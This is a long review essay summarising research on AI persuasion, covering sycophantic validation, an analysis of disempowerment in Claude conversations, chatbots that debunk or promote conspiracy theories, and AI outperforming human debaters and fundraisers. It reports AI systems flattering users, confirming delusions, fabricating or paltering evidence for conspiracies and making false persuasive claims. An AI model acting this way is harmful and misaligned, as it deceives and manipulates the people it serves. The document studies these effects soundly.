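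*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, a chatbot instructed to validate people made their political beliefs more extreme and more certain than an ordinary chatbot or a control condition did. People who had talked to the validating chatbot also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People enjoyed a disagreeable chatbot less, and according to the same summary, it did not make them more moderate.

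Rathje and colleagues, quoted by PsyPost, conclude that people show a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". PsyPost also reports that people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them. People tended to miss the bias of a chatbot that shared their opinions. They had less reason to look for it, since an argument for something they already believed would rarely sound slanted. The work was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it.

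A person doesn't have to be vain or careless for agreement to mislead her. United Nations University describes a mathematical model of an "Ideal Bayesian", an imaginary person who updates her beliefs perfectly when she gets new evidence. Even she can reach a confident false belief if her chatbot is sycophantic. One simple way for this to happen is that she misjudges how readily it agrees. Suppose she starts out giving her idea a 1% chance of being true. She assumes that the chatbot endorses 90% of true ideas and 30% of false ones, so she triples the odds every time it agrees with a new version of the idea. After five endorsements her odds are

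(1 / 99) × 3⁵ ≈ 2.45

which is a probability of about 71%. If the chatbot in fact endorses everything, she has learned nothing and should still be at 1%. Her arithmetic was perfect, and her only mistake was to think that the chatbot would have objected to a bad idea.

### What Claude users approved of and regretted

Experiments cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the paper's four authors, worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had versions of Claude read and label the conversations.

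They were looking for what they call disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really her own, or act against her values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the team mainly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's great power over what patients believe about their health, which doctors usually use for the patients' benefit.

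| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms that a government plot is real | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across her life | About 1 in 6,000 |

In the paper, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate for actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the rate for value judgments comes from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, with moderate or severe potential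 of some kind in about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development.

Where users' beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. Some users claimed to be prophets or the targets of organised stalking, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually sought this validation and then built on it, and most of these conversations escalated.

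The labels are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human's rating except in cases the human rated severe.

The team also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This suggests that the user-feedback signal OpenAI added to its training in April 2025 would have favoured them. However, the researchers did not know how the same users would have rated a franker reply, and people who rate replies may not be typical users.

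The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted in a way they would not otherwise have chosen. Users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of beliefs that Claude had validated, and most of them still held those beliefs. In the rated data, such conversations still got more approval than average.

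By contrast, conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average when people had acted against their own values or judgment. Typically, they had sent a partner, a relative or an ex a message that Claude drafted, and it had gone badly. Users wrote "It wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". Part of the contrast comes from the method, because the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation will rate it poorly. But the contrast also fits the case of the candle seller. Someone who sends a bad message can get an angry reply within the hour, while someone with a false belief about a conspiracy may never come across anything that contradicts it. Neither figure includes people who came to regret what happened only later and never came back to tell Claude.

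Sharma's team tested whether training on approval makes a model steadily worse. They used a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and which developers use to score answers during training. This one had also been trained for honesty and harmlessness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each of 360 invented conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the preference model picked the best answer from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the sets grew, though it would have risen if the preference model had favoured them. This suggests that approval need not outweigh other goals when they are part of the score, which agrees with OpenAI's account of its main signal, but this preference model did not correct the problem either.

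### When people want warmth

Anthropic says that in the vast majority of personal conversations the chatbot's influence is helpful and often empowering. The company has an interest in saying so, and it concedes on its page about outside research that studies published by AI labs ["often answer the lab's questions"]. But the figures are consistent with its claim, since even in the riskiest category about 92% of conversations had no more than mild potential to disempower anyone.

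Validation can also be accurate. Someone who blames herself for a violent partner's temper needs to hear that it is not her fault, and a chatbot that gave a balanced view of both sides would be advising her worse. Even undeserved validation can comfort people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and raised their self-esteem, but over time they came to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. Ratings collected at the end of each chat would reflect the comfort but not this later effect.

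Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they wrote of losing a friend when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, the company brought it back for paying subscribers. Some users have become attached to Claude too. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues labelled as showing moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and romantic partnerships were also common. Nearly all of these users were attached to the AI itself rather than to an invented character like Charlotte.

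Grief for a chatbot is good evidence that the user valued it, but it does not establish that she was deceived. She may have known that a program was producing the kind words and liked them anyway. Her grief also does not establish that the chatbot was good for her, since people miss even friends who encouraged their worst decisions.

OpenAI could satisfy many of these users without flattering them, if what they miss is the warmth. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from the verdict, so some people read a warm, informal message telling them they were wrong and others read a cold one telling them they were right. The verdict affected whether people thought they were in the right and whether they wanted to make amends, but the tone had no significant effect on either.

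## Conversations that lower and raise belief in conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also change people's minds by contradicting them. Conspiracy beliefs seem hard to change this way, because many psychologists think people hold them to satisfy a need for certainty or control that evidence does not meet. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested that view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* on 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory.

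Participants described a conspiracy theory in their own words and gave their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a one-sentence summary, and participants rated their confidence in the summary from 0 to 100. The model then argued against their particular reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

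Belief fell by about 20% on average. It fell 16.8 points further than in the control group in the first of two experiments, and 12.3 points further in the second. After the conversation, 27% of the treated participants in the first experiment rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three quarters of the treated participants therefore still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false.

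A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not fall significantly among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

### How long the change lasts

The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief was almost the same as it had been right after the conversation. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

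This effect lasted much longer than the political persuasion by GPT-4o described earlier, most of which had faded after a month. Nobody has established why, but perhaps voters keep hearing arguments from the other side, while someone who has stopped believing that the moon landing was faked rarely hears new arguments that it was.

Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, doubts that the conversations removed people's reasons for believing. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." If he is right, people who lose one theory should look for another. However, participants' average belief in 15 well-known theories fell by about 3 points after the conversation and was still 2.5 points lower two months later. They could have adopted a theory not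 on the list, but there is no sign that they replaced one popular theory with another.

The published numbers later needed correcting. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article and the analysis code had applied different rules for excluding participants, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. In September 2026 the study's authors added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months.

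Participants seem to have changed their minds mainly because of what the chatbot told them, rather than because they saw it as an authority. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in a study of 955 people that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time, and only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect, reducing the fall in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still almost 11 points among people whose trust was well below average.

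### Arguing for the theory

If people respond to what look like facts, a chatbot might also persuade them with false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In every experiment except the third, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

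One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. It dropped to 10% after a second chatbot corrected the false claims.

The table shows the average changes in points. An AI fact-checker with web access rated the chatbot's checkable claims in support of the theory, and the last column shows the share it rated false.

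| Model | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, safeguards removed** | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| **GPT-4o, standard** | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| **GPT-4o, told to be accurate** | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| **Grok 4** | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the theory in 97% of bunking conversations with or without them.

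These experiments had no control group, because people in earlier control groups had hardly changed their minds. Random assignment still establishes the gap between the bunking and debunking groups, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment. It is less certain how much of the gap came from each. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points without any persuasion, bunking raised belief by 15.6 points and debunking lowered it by 10.1.

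Large changes were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 7% in the bunking group. The researchers think truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. The scale could explain part of the difference, though, because the average starting point was 55. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but rise by only 35.

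Before participants in the bunking group left, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information. A new chatbot, which had the whole transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So the new beliefs were easy to reverse within minutes when the correction addressed exactly what the first chatbot had written, but people misled at home rarely get such help. No one knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, because the researchers could not ethically leave people misled for two months to find out.

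### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the rise in belief after bunking shrank by roughly two thirds. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points.

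When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements, which the researchers call paltering. For example, it could tell someone worried about aircraft trails that governments have seeded clouds to produce rain and that some trails last for hours. Both statements would pass a fact-check, but neither is evidence of a plot to control behaviour.

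Models that made false claims more often were not clearly more persuasive. Gemini's claims in support of the conspiracy theories were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but Claude raised belief at least as much.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually did not follow the instruction to promote the theory. It argued for the theory in 21% of bunking conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and refused in nearly all the rest. Belief fell by 14 points in the group it was supposed to mislead. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour. But someone who wants to mislead others can choose a different model, and Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of bunking conversations.

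### Why people liked the chatbot that misled them

Participants in the first experiment rated the bunking chatbot more favorably than the debunking one. They gave it 6.2 out of 10 for providing information they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking chatbot, and rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking.

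The second experiment gave similar ratings, though its difference in trust was not quite statistically significant. (One sentence in the paper, which pools all four experiments, gives the advantage to debunking. It contradicts the abstract, the discussion and the separate results, so it is probably a slip.)

These ratings have causes unrelated to honesty. Someone who half believes a theory has probably already heard the official account, while fabricated evidence is new to everyone. Participants had also picked theories they found partly credible, so the bunking chatbot confirmed their suspicions while the debunking one challenged them. People enjoy agreement, as they enjoy flattery. Participants could also hardly check a dozen factual claims during a five- or six-minute conversation.

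Liking and trust could serve as a warning only if people liked a dishonest chatbot less. Suppose we pick one person from each group at random. The groups' ratings for new information differed by 0.37 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that the misled person gave the higher rating is

Φ(0.37 / √2) ≈ 0.60

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Anyone who used this impression to pick out the honest chatbot would do worse than by tossing a coin. The ratings for bias were so similar that they would do no better than the coin.

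The researchers did not ask participants whether they felt manipulated, but people who find a chatbot informative, collaborative and no more biased than an honest one are unlikely to feel that way. Most of those the chatbot persuaded are probably like the mattress buyer who enjoys the chat and leaves convinced.

Misplaced trust may also make people easier to persuade again. Across the four experiments, participants who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. However, the extra trust people gained from being misled was small, and nobody tested whether it made a second deception easier.

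### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote two social media posts about their theory, one before and one after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.

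Bunking had much less effect on the posts. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory rose by about 9 percentage points after conversations with Claude or Grok and by 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory, the share fell by 21 points.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately suspect, because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. If so, counting conspiracy posts would miss much of a chatbot's influence. Participants rated only their intention to share, though, and people may be less careful when a post takes one click.

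A claim can also spread through a few people with large audiences. Euronews (2026) reports that conservative American influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X shared screenshots from a chatbot called Uncensored AI. In one, the chatbot blamed Israeli intelligence for the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. There is no evidence for this, and the authorities have identified a 22-year-old man from Utah as the alleged killer. The screenshots do not show whether the chatbot changed the influencers' minds or just gave them something to cite.

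### Theories that are still forming

Decades of evidence are available against old conspiracy theories, but there is very little to cite in the first days after a shooting. A team that included Rand tested debunking at that early stage, first after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after Kirk's killing. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the two experiments, which the team published in the journal PNAS. All 1,514 participants held conspiracy beliefs about the event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, the preprint of the first experiment, reports, for example, that some Democrats thought the attempt on Trump was faked and some Republicans called it an inside job.

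One group discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. Another read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and citations, and a control group talked with the chatbot about cats and dogs. Discussing the theory lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the control group and was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. This implies that the fact sheet lowered belief by about 1 to 1.4 points.

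The chatbot answered each person's own reasons, but it may also have held their attention longer than a list did, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. In an experiment in *Just the Facts*, a single message replying to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. This is limited evidence, but the back-and-forth seems to matter less than whether the text addresses what the person thinks.

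The chatbot relied more on warnings against jumping to conclusions when little was known, and more on facts when they were available. This seems the right approach, because early official accounts are sometimes wrong, and a chatbot that confidently defended one could talk someone out of a suspicion that later proved correct. Telling people "we don't know yet" is good advice whether or not their suspicion turns out to be correct.

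The team questioned the first experiment's participants again two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life. Those who had talked with the chatbot about the first attempt had about half the other participants' odds of believing that the authorities would hide the truth about the second. If 40% of the other participants believed this, half the odds would mean 25%. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive, so it is unclear whether one conversation protects people against the next theory.

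### From paid participants to committed believers

The participants in these experiments were Americans who answer online surveys for money, not people recruited at gatherings of conspiracy theorists. Costello and colleagues point out that people joined the debunking studies without knowing the subject, and that few left once they learned it. Participants therefore hadn't volunteered because they wanted to argue about conspiracies, but they were still people willing to answer a stranger's questions.

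Belief also fell among strong believers in these samples, though often by less than among other participants. Among participants in the 2024 study who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.4. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was 7.3 points when most of a person's friends and family agreed with the theory.

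Rating a theory's importance on a slider is a weak measure of commitment, however, because someone can call a theory extremely important without having lost a job over it or made all her friends through it. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested people active in conspiracy groups, and that many entrenched believers would probably not choose to talk to such a chatbot. That reluctance could matter more than the size of the effect. If a conversation lowers belief by 6 points but only one committed believer in 20 agrees to talk, average belief among committed believers falls by 0.3 points.

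Rand favours having chatbots reply publicly to conspiracy posts. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), he points out that other people who open the comments will read the reply too. Public replies would reach people who never asked for a debate, but many of them would be bystanders rather than believers, and they would not be paid to read to the end.

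Everyone in the bunking experiments began unsure, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic or make a believer more extreme. But unsure people are the ones who might ask a chatbot whether a theory is true without being paid to. How often it would mislead them depends mostly on its developer and on whoever writes its system prompt. Rand told the Journal that commercial chatbots generally give good information, but they also try to please the user and could have instructions not to be accurate.

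Allan Brooks responded to contrary evidence much as some of these participants did. But psychiatric delusions resist such evidence, so we have no reason to expect that a chatbot could argue a psychotic patient out of one just because debunking worked on survey participants.

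## AI against debaters and fundraisers: arguments, tailoring and donations

The conspiracy experiments compared chatbots with small talk, fact sheets or other chatbots, so they don't show whether a skilled person could have changed as many minds. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

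In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then discussed the proposal for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The models used for persuasion included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers instructed them to rely on information.

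### The human persuaders

| Persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members of the public** | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Tournament winners** | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 19 | £140 | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
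| **43 of the same debaters, coached** | 43 | £30 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed for three weeks to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics by vote, and every other group had to argue about the same ones. The best performers in each group except the first could win up to £1,000. The debaters also earned about £159 each in bonuses, based on how they did compared with the AI in each conversation.

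The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, roughly 55% more than the debaters did. The largest estimated effect for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

Some participants changed much more than average. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) summarises a news feature in *Science* about a 45-year-old British woman who completely opposed harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads. After a conversation with Claude, her agreement rose from 0 to 84.7. Many of Claude's claims were inaccurate or false.

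The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, with an uncertainty range from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. When the debaters were compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

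Limiting the AI's speed and reply length worked better. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about as little as the debaters. In that group, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, plus or minus 1.7.

So the AI wrote more than five times as many words as a champion, but each word was no more persuasive. The researchers changed speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The rules also made it harder for people to keep up. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and nobody could start typing while waiting for a reply. A debater with eight hours of notes might have closed some of the gap by pasting in prepared paragraphs.

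The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but over text they also couldn't use their voices or see when someone was losing interest, as they can in person. The result applies to text conversations between strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than either a debater or an AI.

### What produces the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more claims of fact. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling of the number of claims counts equally.

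The number of claims doesn't explain everything, however. If 1.6 additional claims were a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, yet the coached debaters did as well as the restricted AI did with 12. People may choose their claims better, or arguments without checkable facts may also help them persuade. The researchers also didn't randomly vary the number of claims on its own, so some other feature of long replies could be responsible.

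Even if claims cause the effect, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given reader. Or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion, while the third exploits a mental shortcut. According to Huxiu, Jennifer Allen of New York University compares the AI's approach to the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic in which a speaker makes more arguments than an opponent can answer. Hackenburg's data do not show which explanation is right.

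Some other explanations had less support. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI was more persuasive than people even though it used fewer emphatic words such as "completely". *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had linked a model's advantage over paid persuaders partly to such words. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

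False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants also had very little sense of when they were reading them. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's impression that the other side had "lied or made things up". Squaring the correlation gives

0.05² = 0.0025

which means that actual inaccuracy explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

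*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier and larger project by many of the same researchers, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and also found that information was important. Reports of the number of participants range from 42,000 to 77,000, presumably because many took part more than once. Simon reports that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model.

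Larger models were more persuasive, but what developers did after the basic training mattered more. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27%. In one form of this training, a second model learns to predict which of several replies will be most persuasive, and the chatbot sends that one. This can make up for a smaller model, so a group that can't afford the largest models might still build a persuasive chatbot.

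The team used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 91,000 of the conversations. The methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them include more claims. But the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). One possible reason is that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them.

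### How much tailoring adds

People who feel manipulated by a chatbot often say that it knew them. *Levers* tested how much knowing about a person helps a model persuade them. In the simplest method, the model received the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it. In another, the researchers trained models on conversations along with people's explanations and nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. In a third, they trained the model that picked replies to use all this information. Tailoring made the models more persuasive, but the gain was small compared with the gains from additional training or a larger model.

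An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). The team published a final version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

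The 81.7% compares GPT-4 with people, however. Measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information. Only GPT-4 with the information clearly beat the humans, but that doesn't establish a clear difference between the two versions. If GPT-4 without the information also had some advantage over people, tailoring accounts for only part of the 81.7%.

Odds also make the effect look larger than it would in points. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people come to agree more with a human opponent. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.7% gives

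0.43 × 1.817 ≈ 0.78

which corresponds to 44 people in 100. Fourteen more people in a hundred is a real difference, but some of them may have moved only slightly. *Levers* measured the average distance people moved.

The estimate is also imprecise because the study divided 820 people among several kinds of debate, so a modest benefit from tailoring could have looked large by chance. The much larger project could detect a small benefit and tell it apart from a large one.

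The two studies could have measured different effects. In an open conversation, people soon tell the chatbot what they think and why, so personal details supplied in advance add little. The details may be more useful in a formal debate, where each side mostly presents its own case. *Levers* therefore found a small effect from giving the chatbot extra information about someone, which doesn't mean that replying to what someone has just written is useless. In the conspiracy experiments, a conversation about people's own reasons was far more effective than a general fact sheet.

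If a user feels that a reply persuaded her because the chatbot knew her, her feeling isn't good evidence that this was the reason. She may be partly right, since the reply probably drew on what she had told it. But an equally long answer to her question, with as many facts and nothing about her, might have persuaded her nearly as much.

The restricted AI in Hackenburg's experiments gives another reason for doubt. It had at least as much access to personal information as the unrestricted one, yet participants rated it 6.8 points lower on how well it understood them. They apparently took longer, fuller replies partly as a sign of understanding. Like Forer's students, they could feel understood for reasons that had little to do with how much the author knew about them.

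*Levers* and Salvi's experiment tested only strangers' views on public policy after a single conversation. A chatbot that a woman had talked to about her marriage for months would have far more information about her than her age and party, and might use it to change what she thinks of her husband.

### Money for Save the Children

Donating costs participants money, unlike changing a rating on a screen. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human fundraisers came from Appco UK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

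After talking with a fundraiser, people gave on average 6.6 pence more than people in the control group. After talking with Claude, they gave 21.3 pence more, about three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Claude persuaded a few more people to give something, but most of its lead came from donors giving more.

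Making many factual claims may not explain the results on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. They told Claude to focus on one kind of information and did not try other instructions. Afterwards, participants rated Claude higher than the fundraisers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might lead people to give, including emotional appeal, anticipated regret and a concrete plan to donate. The ratings might be uniformly higher only because people who had decided to donate thought well of whoever had asked them.

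The donation was real, but it came from a bonus that participants had just received. Appco's own donors gave an average of

£824,297 / 22,583 ≈ £36.50

from their own money, and to a fundraiser they could have walked past. Someone who parts with 21 pence more of an unexpected pound after a friendly ten-minute chat won't necessarily set up a monthly payment. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect of either Claude or the fundraisers.

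### Voters and earlier comparisons

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policy. David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published a study in Nature in December 2025 in which chatbots campaigned for candidates in three real elections. PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen* reports that the American part had more than 2,300 participants. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect measured for television-style adverts in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him.

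In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points. Rand told AFP that roughly one participant in ten there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). He added that saying how you will vote is not the same as voting that way. The largest shift came when 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, according to Scientific American. Few voters can have known much about that proposal, so a chatbot could tell them more that was new than it could about Trump, whom most Americans had heard about for years.

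Again, the chatbots seem to have persuaded people mostly through evidence, since those that could not use facts were much less persuasive. The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the ones supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims. Rand thinks they were reproducing a pattern in their online training text. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, adds that the chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at strengthening supporters' views.

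Earlier research had found no general advantage for AI over people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines seven studies that compared the two directly. The average difference was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because many of the older experiments used weaker models, and some compared single messages, where an AI cannot answer objections or keep adding facts. In one experiment described by Huxiu, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer and his colleagues found that political messages of about 200 words were about equally persuasive whether people or AI wrote them. Hackenburg's team got a similar result in 2026 when they limited a much newer model to short, slow messages. Willer suspects that persuasion can't get enormously better,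 because people have studied it for thousands of years and may already be near the limit.

### Getting people to talk

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to a paid conversation, so the experiments didn't test getting someone's attention, which Simon considers the difficult part. He adds that shifting a view someone already holds is even harder.

Huxiu's summary of the feature in Science gives a striking example. Researchers at Yale advertised on Facebook, offering people a dollar to discuss politics with an AI. The advert reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages. Suppose that the conversation moved each of those 73 by 10 points. The average change among everyone who saw the advert would be

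10 × 73 / 8,000 ≈ 0.09 points

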